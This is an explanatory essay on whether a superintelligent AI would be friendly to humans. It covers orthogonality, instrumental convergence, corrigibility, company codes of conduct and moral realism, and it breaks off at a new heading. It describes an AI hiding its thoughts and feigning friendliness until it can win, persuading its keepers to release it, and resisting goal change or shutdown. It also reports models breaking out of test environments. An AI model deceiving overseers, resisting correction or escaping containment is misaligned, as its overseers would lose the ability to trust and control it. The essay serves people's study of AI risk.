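# Would a superintelligent AI be friendly to humans, and is the question urgent?

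## The question and the argument that makes it urgent

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. None exists yet, but the leading AI companies openly aim to build machines that can do anything a person can, and such machines might not stay at the human level for long. People disagree about whether a superintelligent AI would treat humans well, and about whether anyone has to settle that now, before one exists. These are separate questions, since someone can think a superintelligence would be very dangerous but is a century away, or expect one within three years and see nothing to fear.

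The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. This demanding standard excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one game and was not vastly better than the best humans even there. It also excludes the scientific community, despite what its members achieve together, because the community is not a single mind and nobody can hold a conversation with it. An AI that outdid every mathematician at mathematics but was mediocre at running a company would fall short too.

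Most of the arguments depend on what such a mind would want, which the field describes using a distinction from philosophy. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. A medical student wants to pass her anatomy exam to get a licence, and wants the licence so that she can treat patients. If she wants to treat patients for no further reason, that is her final goal and the others are instrumental. An AI "wants" a result, or has it as a goal, if it chooses its actions by how well they bring that result about, whether or not it feels anything. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) argued that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, in reply to people who thought that a machine without pleasure or pain could have none.

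Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and the goals its makers, or people generally, want it to have. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with its owner but disastrous for everyone else, so being aligned with someone is not enough to make an AI friendly.

### How companies make present models

Today's most capable AI systems are language models, and nobody writes goals into them line by line. Companies make them in two stages, starting with pretraining. A network of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, takes in some text and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make what actually came next more probable. (In symbols, it lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual continuation.) After trillions of words, most of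 them written by people, the network can continue almost any document plausibly, which requires a great deal of knowledge about the world and how people think.

A model that continues documents is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. They first train it to imitate examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and each attempt is scored by a person, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs correctly. Training adjusts the network's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting network usually behaves as the scores encouraged it to. Its developers cannot simply read from its numbers whether it has final goals, or what those goals are. They have to infer this from its behaviour and from still incomplete methods for examining the network's internals.

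### From Good's docile machine to Bostrom's paperclips

People worried about machines taking control long before the technology existed. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) quotes the remark in a timeline of early ideas about the danger. In 1965 Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, described how machines could become so capable. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would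 be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People often leave out that proviso when they quote the passage, as the documentary maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The proviso is odd because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, which Good wrote with the Cold War in mind. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

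Good's record as a forecaster is mixed. He guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978. But he also expected people to train an intelligent machine much as they train a baby, using demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it. Companies now do something fairly similar.

It is doubtful that an AI far cleverer than its masters would stay docile for long, and the term "friendly AI" marks a shift away from relying on docility. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design study, used it for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, even after it has advanced far past the human level. Designers therefore cannot rely on the AI being too dim to get round a safeguard, or on its believing something false, because such precautions work for a while and then fail as the AI improves. Yudkowsky also told designers to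 assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so it has to act well because of its own aims.

Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that a superintelligence's motives have to be right from the start. The first superintelligence might well have no rival, and could then bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it. Confining it to an isolated computer with only a text channel might not help, since it might persuade its keepers to let it out. It would also be unlikely to correct its own goals, because an agent judges every option by the goals it has at the time, including whether to change them. If it wants X, turning itself into something that wants Y would make X less likely, so it has a reason to refuse.

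This is reassuring if the AI starts out friendly. Bostrom's other example, a deliberately silly one, is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to give it a better goal, so its makers would be stuck with the one they had chosen. The reasoning applies to a mind with one clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom allowed that humans may not have minds like that. It is far from obvious that a language model does. Bostrom still thought the total risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help against other dangers, such as war with advanced nanotechnology.

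### The argument in four steps

By 2016 Yudkowsky had boiled the case down to four statements. He put them to the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan printed them on his blog with a reply to each. In plainer words they run:

1. Intelligence can serve any goal, so an AI will not be nice automatically.
2. For most goals, humans are an obstacle or a resource.
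3. AI capability may grow very fast, or end up very far above ours, or both.
4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem to be solved.

The first statement rests on a view of intelligence as skill in finding means to an end. If you change the right sign in a chess program, the same search that looked for ways to win will look for ways to lose, just as capably. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which minds people will build.

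The second statement introduces the danger. An AI that wants paperclips has nothing against people, but it could make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies, so leaving them alone would mean fewer paperclips. It would also benefit from resources, better technology and improvements to itself, as would an AI that wanted something quite different. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Yudkowsky's list of such means, which goes further than most, includes persuading the programmers that the AI is friendly, hiding its real thoughts from them, and showing no sign of trouble until it is nearly certain to win. If that is right, good behaviour from a capable AI is weaker evidence of friendliness than it looks, because an unfriendly AI would also behave well until it was ready to act.

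These two statements are about friendliness: what a superintelligence might want and what would follow for people. Their meaning doesn't depend on whether the first superintelligence arrives next spring or in 2500. The third statement is about time. It concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the size of the gap at the end of it. This is the statement Caplan found implausible.

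The question is urgent only if an AI may have the wrong goals and may also get so far ahead that nobody can correct it. If AIs have strange goals and some reason to resist correction, but improve gradually and never get far ahead of the people and other machines watching them, then a bad one does some damage, its owners switch it off, and engineers learn from the failure, which is roughly how people made boilers and aircraft safe. That is a real problem, but not obviously one that anybody must solve beforehand. If capability instead shoots up within weeks, but wisdom and decency come with it, the speed is good news. When both risks are present, people can't rely on learning from mistakes, so they have to solve the problem before such an AI is built.

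Even so, the premise "not automatically nice" claims too little for the four-step argument to work. It would be true even if AIs were nearly always nice because their makers took some trouble. To show that the problem is critical, one also needs to know how likely the wrong goals are, which depends on how people build the AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which under an earlier name published Yudkowsky's 2001 study, has since made a much stronger claim. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and that if researchers build one with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. That claim needs evidence about training, which the orthogonality thesis cannot provide.

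The argument also gives no date. The third step is about how fast things may go once they are under way, not when they start. Yudkowsky insisted on this difference in a comment under Caplan's post, where he said that nobody had good knowledge of the year. So a "critical" problem is urgent now only if superintelligence might arrive before people could finish making it friendly. That depends on how much time is left and how long the work would take, and nobody knows either.

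People who have thought about the question give five main answers. Those who accept the argument mostly expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to humans by default, which in their view would be about as deadly as hostility. Others think that a mind that reasons better than people about everything would also reason better about right and wrong, and would act accordingly. A third group trusts training, arguing that developers already shape how models behave and can keep doing so as the models grow stronger. A fourth argues that the AI would gain more by leaving people alone, or by dealing with them, than by attacking them. Some critics think the question is wrongly posed, either because they doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent concept or because they think the question distracts from the people and companies who control AI.

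### Why the question reached the public in 2026

For most of its history this was a subject for philosophers, a few small institutes and the safety teams of AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Colleagues backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Within a week Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton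 of Anthropic had left for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Liu, *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, 2026). Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but far fewer people saw them. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views. Coxon's warning spread further partly because of that summer's news. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the public was receptive because Americans had already turned against data centres that spring. It also raises the possibility that a belief can spread mainly because people keep hearing it. This can happen to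 a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right. Some critics suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, but Axios' reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and had found them increasingly frightened.

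## What it would mean for a superintelligence to be friendly

Yudkowsky's definition of friendly AI leaves open what counts as a benefit to humans and who decides. People who argue about friendliness have at least five different standards in mind, and an AI could meet one while badly failing another.

- Care: the AI has people's welfare as a final goal. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has proposed a version modelled on mothers.
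- Obedience: the AI does what people tell it to do. Microsoft wants something close to this, with limits.
- Corrigibility: the AI lets the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or shut it down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks developers should aim for an AI of this kind.
- Non-interference: the AI leaves people and the things they need alone, and pursues its own aims elsewhere. This is more often a hope about an AI that has turned out wrong than a plan for building one. The philosopher Will MacAskill comes nearest to a plan, suggesting in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people pay AIs that have goals of their own and make contracts with them.
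- Good rule: the AI has final authority over human affairs and uses it well. The best-known design is one that Yudkowsky published in 2004.

### Care, and what people would want if they knew more

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, because the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. The comparison illustrates care better than control. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but only because she cares that it is crying, and it can't stop her from taking scissors away. Babies also grow up to be their mothers' equals, whereas humans would never catch up with a superintelligence. A mother also usually puts her own child ahead of other people's.

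A carer also needs some idea of what is good for the people in its care, who are often wrong about it themselves. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew more his "volition", and applies the idea to moral choices too. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That future Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

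The 2004 proposal was that a superintelligence should work out what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had matured together rather than each alone. It would then act where those imagined wishes agree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference among 10% of people could cancel out a weak and confused one among another 60%.

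Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant, wiser selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI shouldn't push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

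Nobody knows how to do the calculation, which Yudkowsky called "something complicated". LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists another problem, that people's values might not converge however long they reflected. The entry also says that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published, because his essay conflated a procedure for starting off a friendly AI with a description of a nice world to live in.

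Even if someone could do the calculation, it would be hard to check. Yudkowsky accepted that people might find their own extrapolated wishes "blankly incomprehensible" if the AI looked far enough ahead, and then nobody living under it could tell a correct answer from a broken one. He thought humans should never override each other's decisions this way, because they are too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky didn't think an AI could simply follow the same rule, because a genie that warned Fred his wish was deadly and then granted it when he insisted would not be helping him.

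### A sovereign or an assistant

An AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes on its own authority would be a sovereign AI, meaning one that acts on its own values and is not under human control. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take over, and although it would act perfectly afterwards, nobody could shut it down.

He traces much of the older pessimism about AI to this picture. If one AI has unlimited power and reshapes everything to suit its goals, a small mistake in those goals could be ruinous. An AI whose designers forgot that people dislike boredom might fill the future with a single pleasant moment, repeated forever. But this is mostly a reason not to give anyone that much power, since few people would trust a human with it either.

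Carlsmith would rather have developers build safe assistants, even once these are superintelligent, that follow instructions without going rogue and help people become wise enough to decide what comes next. An assistant can have some odd values and still be safe, provided they don't lead it to seize power, so this standard is much lower than perfection. It may still be too hard to meet, because an AI that works hard towards long-term results has a reason to avoid being switched off. Whether training can reliably overcome that in a superintelligence is a separate dispute.

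Carlsmith distinguishes a corrigible AI from an obedient one, though some people use "corrigible" to mean obedient. His example is what he calls a conscientious objector, an AI that refuses some orders but is no harder to correct than one that obeys them all. If the company that runs it tells it to help frame an innocent person, it refuses and explains why. If the company then decides to retrain it or shut it down, it does not lie, hide or sabotage the attempt.

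Carlsmith notes that most humans are not corrigible in this sense, since they would resist anyone who tried to kill or brainwash them. But they mostly obey the law and get on with their neighbours. Perhaps an AI could be safe in the same way, but humans behave like this among people roughly as powerful as themselves.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a man knows he is drinking himself to death and tells his AI to order more whisky, but the AI refuses and locks the liquor cabinet. In a second case, an AI does whatever a country's ruler says, and he tells it to find and arrest his opponents. In a third case, everyone has good food, good health and plenty to do, but an AI makes every important decision and nobody can change that.

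| Meaning of "friendly" | Stops people harming themselves | Obeys a tyrant | Keeps everyone comfortable and powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Satisfied, if welfare means health | Failed | Satisfied, if welfare means comfort |
| Obedience | Failed | Satisfied, towards the tyrant | Failed once people ask for power back |
| Corrigibility | Satisfied, if its overseers can make it stop | Satisfied, if the tyrant is its overseer | Failed |
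| Non-interference | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Good rule | Satisfied, if a good ruler may overrule people for their health | Failed | Satisfied, if ruling well means keeping people content |

Care and good rule lead to the same judgment in every case. This is a worry for care as a standard of friendliness, because a carer with enough power who is certain that it knows best becomes a ruler. Counting control over one's own life as part of welfare avoids this problem. The comfortable world then fails the test of care, but it becomes unclear whether the AI should have locked the cabinet.

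Corrigibility distinguishes the locked cabinet from the comfortable world, because only in the first case can people still have the AI's behaviour changed. It offers less protection against the tyrant. Even an AI that acts as a conscientious objector, refusing to make the arrests but not resisting retraining, is a limited safeguard, because a tyrant who controls the training can continue until it stops refusing. The refusal gains some time and may alert the public, but after that the outcome depends on who has the right to correct the AI.

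An AI committed to non-interference would not do any of these things to people, but it also would not cure their diseases or protect them from a less scrupulous AI.

### Would a kind superintelligence still be a master?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers getting control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owners were. He relies on Philip Pettit's version of republican political philosophy, in which a person is free only if nobody dominates them. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make, so a slave is dominated even if the master never gives an order. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the weaker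 party's interests and opinions.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power over people would be arbitrary even if it interfered only in their interests, because people must also be able to contest a decision and, if the answer doesn't convince them, stop it. Citizens have this power over a government because in the last resort they can overthrow it, but a superintelligence could outwit every attempt to overthrow it. Asking for people's views first would not change this. Sparrow applies the argument even to an AI that is certain never to want to hurt anyone, because it could still hurt people if it wanted to, though he admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. In his view, only an AI that was unable to form the wish would leave people free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous if its idea of people's interests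 were slightly wrong.

But people already depend on institutions they can't control. A patient can't inspect the blood supply, and a single voter can't change a central bank's policy. A defender of Sparrow could answer that institutions need staff, soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate if enough of them object, while a superintelligence with its own machines might not need any people.

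Nuclear weapons are a harder example for Sparrow's argument. A Chilean has no vote in the United States or Russia and no means of overthrowing either government, though either could destroy Chile. By Pettit's definition this is domination, and it is a bad thing, but few Chileans would say it makes them slaves. So the argument shows that people would lose something important under a kind superintelligence. It does not show that the loss would outweigh, say, the end of most diseases, and Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become pets. (His own conclusion is that people should think again about researching AI at all.)

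Safe assistants also do poorly on his test. A corrigible superintelligence accepts being shut down because it is disposed to, and it could refuse if that disposition changed. Its overseers would still depend on its goodwill, and everyone else would depend both on its goodwill and on the overseers.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic have chosen

AI companies now write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. In November 2025 Microsoft set up a team to build superintelligence, and the team's head, Mustafa Suleyman, promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). In September 2026 Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*.

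The overriding objective of Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct is that humans keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). Models must not try to evade human oversight. They must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). They must also refuse to help with biological or nuclear weapons or to carry out offensive cyber operations, so the draft requires corrigibility with a list of refusals rather than plain obedience. The draft had not shaped any model when it came out. Microsoft planned to revise it after a public consultation and use the new version from 2027.

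Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It too puts safety first, which mainly means that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. But Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own and to refuse seriously wrong orders, even from Anthropic. This is close to Carlsmith's conscientious objector. Anthropic reasons that if training has given Claude bad values, people can still correct it, and if training has failed to make it accept correction, it may at least be decent.

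The two companies therefore agree that people should be able to overrule the AI, and differ mainly over how much of its own character it should have. The difference would show when someone asks for something that is wrong but not on any list of prohibited requests, such as a letter meant to frighten a tenant out of a legal right. A model with its own values has a reason to object, but it might also push those values on users who never asked for moral advice. Wiblin remarked that many people are creeped out by the idea of an AI with an agenda for improving them.

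MacAskill looked for a middle position between an AI that is like a hammer, equally useful for hitting a nail or somebody's head, and an AI with goals entirely its own. He would give AIs some broad, uncontroversial concern for other people and have them help users reflect, without promoting a particular moral view.

### Friendly to whom?

A promise that humans will control a superintelligence doesn't specify which humans. MacAskill told Wiblin that a few people in a few companies currently decide what character AIs have. He thinks these choices are "like writing instructions to god" if they carry over to superintelligence.

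Disagreement is easier to live with when there are many AI assistants. Two people in a custody dispute can each have an AI lawyer, and a judge decides between them as judges do now. The obvious weakness is that two countries at war can each have an AI general. A sovereign AI could stop the war, but it would also have to decide the custody case and every other question that divides people.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed basing the AI's goals on the wishes of all humanity, to avoid favouring anyone. Somebody still has to decide whose wishes count. Bostrom has asked whether embryos or people with severe dementia should be included, and has warned that if only humans are, the result might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. The AI can't work this out by extrapolating people's wishes, because it first needs to know whose wishes to extrapolate.

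MacAskill doubts that any single person or group could be trusted to choose for everyone. He thinks that any one actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflecting on them, and that people who rise to absolute power are worse than a random sample and have no equals left to argue with. If governments are going to build a superintelligence, he would rather have several democracies do it together than the United States alone. Any one democracy might turn authoritarian during the transition, but five are unlikely to do so together, and each would want rules that stop the AI from helping another member's leader seize power. He admits a "huge tension" in this plan, since a project meant to prevent a power grab could become one. Countries outside the coalition would also have no guarantee that an AI friendly to its members would be friendly to them.

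## Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent mind to acquire good goals by itself. It is natural to hope that it would, because people who learn more about the world often come to reject cruelties their ancestors accepted, and a mind that outdid everyone at physics and medicine might outdo everyone at ethics too. If intelligence did bring good goals, people would have less reason to argue over standards of friendliness.

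### Three claims under one name

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

The thesis is qualified with "more or less" because it has exceptions. Armstrong defends it in *General Purpose Intelligence* but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent couldn't function if its goal were so complicated that checking it took twenty years. These exceptions provide little reassurance, because a goal like "make as many paperclips as possible" is short and doesn't involve being stupid.

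People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a brilliant mind that cares only about paperclips is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds a stronger claim, that such a mind need be no more complicated or twisted than one with nicer goals. This compares the finished minds and leaves open whether one would be harder to produce by training. People are frightened by a further claim, that somebody will probably build such a mind. That doesn't follow from the other two, just as manufacturers don't sell cars without brakes even though such cars are possible and simpler than cars with them.

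In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom made no claim about how often clever AIs would be kind. The name adds to the confusion because statisticians call two quantities orthogonal when they are uncorrelated. Someone who takes the word in that sense will think Bostrom has shown that a clever AI is no more likely to be kind than a stupid one.

### From Hume to paperclips

The philosopher David Hume held that reason can't move anyone to act without some desire. A driver can work out that the bridge ahead has collapsed, but she brakes because she wants to live. On this view, more reasoning would make an AI better at getting what it wants but wouldn't give it new desires.

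Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, builds the same separation into a formula. A rational agent picks the action *a* that makes this sum largest:

Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. The number *p* is how likely the agent thinks an outcome is if it takes the action, and *u* is how much it wants that outcome. The formula therefore separates everything the agent knows, which goes into *p*, from everything it cares about, which goes into *u*. Suppose one factory would certainly make 1,000 paperclips. Another has an even chance of making 10,000 or none, and would poison a river either way. An AI that counts each paperclip as 1 and cares about nothing else scores the first factory at 1,000 and the second at 5,000, so it builds the second. An AI that expects the same outcomes, including the poisoned river, but subtracts a million for the poisoning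 builds the first.

Bostrom thought that Hume's view supported his own thesis, but that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have a desire strong enough to override them.

The argument for Arbital's stronger version starts with a hypothetical in which rich aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty planning how to make them. They would open mines and study metallurgy, and they would still take breaks to eat so that they could keep working. If people can make these plans for the money, an AI could make the same plans because it wants paperclips.

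Even a very intelligent AI might not see its goal as pointless and drop it, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. Arbital's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. He would refuse it because he can foresee the murders, and a paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse a pill that made it kind.

A different objection is that a mind with one overriding goal would be useless. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that an AI trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and nesting birds, every remedy for each, and how the remedies interfere with one another, which is more than any computer could get through. Humans cope because their many values and habits rule out most options before they consciously consider them,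 and he thinks language models have picked up something similar from human text. This is a good reason not to expect an AI that literally calculates the best plan. But a mind can have a good sense of what is relevant without caring about it for its own sake, just as a professional poker player who is bored by poker still notices which cards matter.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Armstrong defends the thesis in three steps, each closer to machines that people might actually build.

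He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power that pursues whatever reward it receives about as well as any agent could. Nobody can run AIXI, but one can imagine it trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve some odd goal, and it is hard to see why it would fail. Anyone who believes that no efficient machine could have that goal must also believe that a human society could not build one, even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive.

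Armstrong argues that an AI at about the human level could have any goal a person can have, because it could be modelled on a person. Human goals vary widely, since saints, serial killers and conceptual artists all have human brains. Such an AI could also pursue many goals that nobody has for their own sake. A man with a gun to his head will work ingeniously toward whatever the gunman wants, without becoming less intelligent. The gunman doesn't need to be clever, because he only has to check whether he is getting what he wants. Armstrong suggests combining the two in one program, with a capable planner whose goal is to survive and a simple monitor that threatens to erase it. The program would work hard toward anything the monitor can measure.

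He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superintelligence, because the process that produces one, such as artificial evolution or an AI improving itself, might lead to only a few goals. To show how odd that would be, he imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. Suppose it is connected to a human-level AI with any goal at all. The human-level AI asks what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that serves its goal best, so the pair together are a superintelligence with that goal. If intelligence always led to the same goals, nobody could build such an oracle. Designers with bad aims would also all have to fail, despite working hard to stop their AI from turning good.

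A believer in convergence could reply that the oracle would have goals too, and might refuse to help a maker of paperclips or mislead it. That is possible, but the reply works only if the same is true of every AI able to make such predictions, however it was built. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that people could build, only to have made it more likely. He sees it as a warning to designers that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals and that they have to put the goals in themselves.

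### Does "intelligence" change its meaning halfway?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case for danger from AI as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They are willing to accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They therefore think the argument fails in the same way as an old example: feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, so feathers can't be dark. Each premise in that example is true in one sense of "light", but the senses differ.

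The premise about goals holds for a narrow kind of intelligence, which finds good ways to reach a goal without evaluating the goal itself. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, has this kind of intelligence. It is superhuman at Go but threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and work out, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off.

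People often step outside the game they are playing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or she may stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon argue that an intelligence broad enough to escape human control would need this ability to consider the wider context, and that it could then examine its own goal as well.

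They illustrate this with two lists of thoughts for an imaginary AlphaGo+++. The first list contains thoughts it needs in order to be frightening, such as that it could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. The second contains thoughts it supposedly never has, such as that some things are more important than its winning at Go, that stabbing a person hurts them, and that it is responsible for its actions. It would be very strange for a mind to have all the thoughts on the first list and none on the second.

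Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives the best reply, which is that the AI can have every thought on both lists. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and skill at moral reasoning is not a goal. A superintelligence might give the best answers anyone has ever given about what it ought to do and still not care. AlphaGo+++ could agree that stabbing hurts people and stab them anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go. Similarly, it might be able to reconsider that goal but have no motive to change it. So "intelligence" can keep its broad meaning throughout, and the argument no longer depends on using the word in two senses.

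Müller and Cannon had considered a similar possibility, an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation. They answered that this was an extra assumption that needs its own support. Humans do reflect on their goals, change them and act on the change, which is strong evidence for Müller and Cannon's view.

Dung offers two explanations of why an AI might differ from people. The first is that people's real final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, given that hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. The second, better explanation is that engineers set what an AI gets rewarded for before it has done any reasoning, and this may fix its goals more firmly than anything fixes a person's.

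People want many things at once, so they can judge one goal by another. When a banker gives up her ambition to become rich so that she can spend more time with her children, she judges the ambition by something else she already cared about. A mind that wanted only to win at Go would have no other goal to judge that one by. An AI with a mixture of goals, as a person has, might well revise some of them after reflection, but the result would depend on the mixture, and the revised goals might be worse.

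### Would it care about moral truth?

Some philosophers hope that an AI could not only think about ethics but also discover moral truths. According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, so torturing people for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares such truths to mathematical theorems, which are the same whether a person, a machine or an extraterrestrial proves them. If ethics is like that, a superintelligence should be better than people at finding out what is right.

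A superintelligent AI that discovered moral truths would still have to act on them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström worked out which views would together guarantee a moral superintelligence: that moral truths exist, that an AI can know them, and that knowing them would move it to act. The third view reflects what philosophers call moral internalism, the idea that moral judgements bring motivation with them. Leaving aside whether anyone can know the truths, the other two views can each be true or false, which gives four possibilities.

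| | Grasping a moral truth moves any rational agent | A rational agent can grasp a moral truth and not care |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | Superintelligence finds them and acts on them | It may know what is right and do something else |
| There are no moral truths | It finds nothing, so its goals come from elsewhere | It finds nothing, so its goals come from elsewhere |

Only the top left cell, where moral realism and internalism are both true, yields a moral AI through intelligence alone. In the other cells, an AI might still behave well because somebody trained it to. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably smaller, because realists are more likely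 than others to reject internalism. The survey doesn't measure how likely these views are to be true, but it does show that only a minority of moral realists also favour internalism.

Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or fully rational in practical matters, and an AI might be neither. Even if an AI's moral judgements did motivate it, some other motive might outweigh the moral one.

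Dung argues that the strongest internalism doesn't help either, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist accepts that such a man can exist, but says he doesn't really judge that he ought to do what he advises and only uses the words the way other people do. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist could say that it never made a sincere moral judgement. That would be correct by the internalist's definition, but it wouldn't have protected anyone.

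Getting into the top left cell therefore requires a claim about how minds work rather than how to use a word. It would have to be true that any mind which understands ethics well enough to predict what people will say about it is also motivated to act ethically, however its builders made it. Sekatskaya, who is sympathetic to the idea of AIs as moral agents, doesn't believe this. She stresses that someone can recognise an obligation and still break it, as people who feel guilty often have.

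### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

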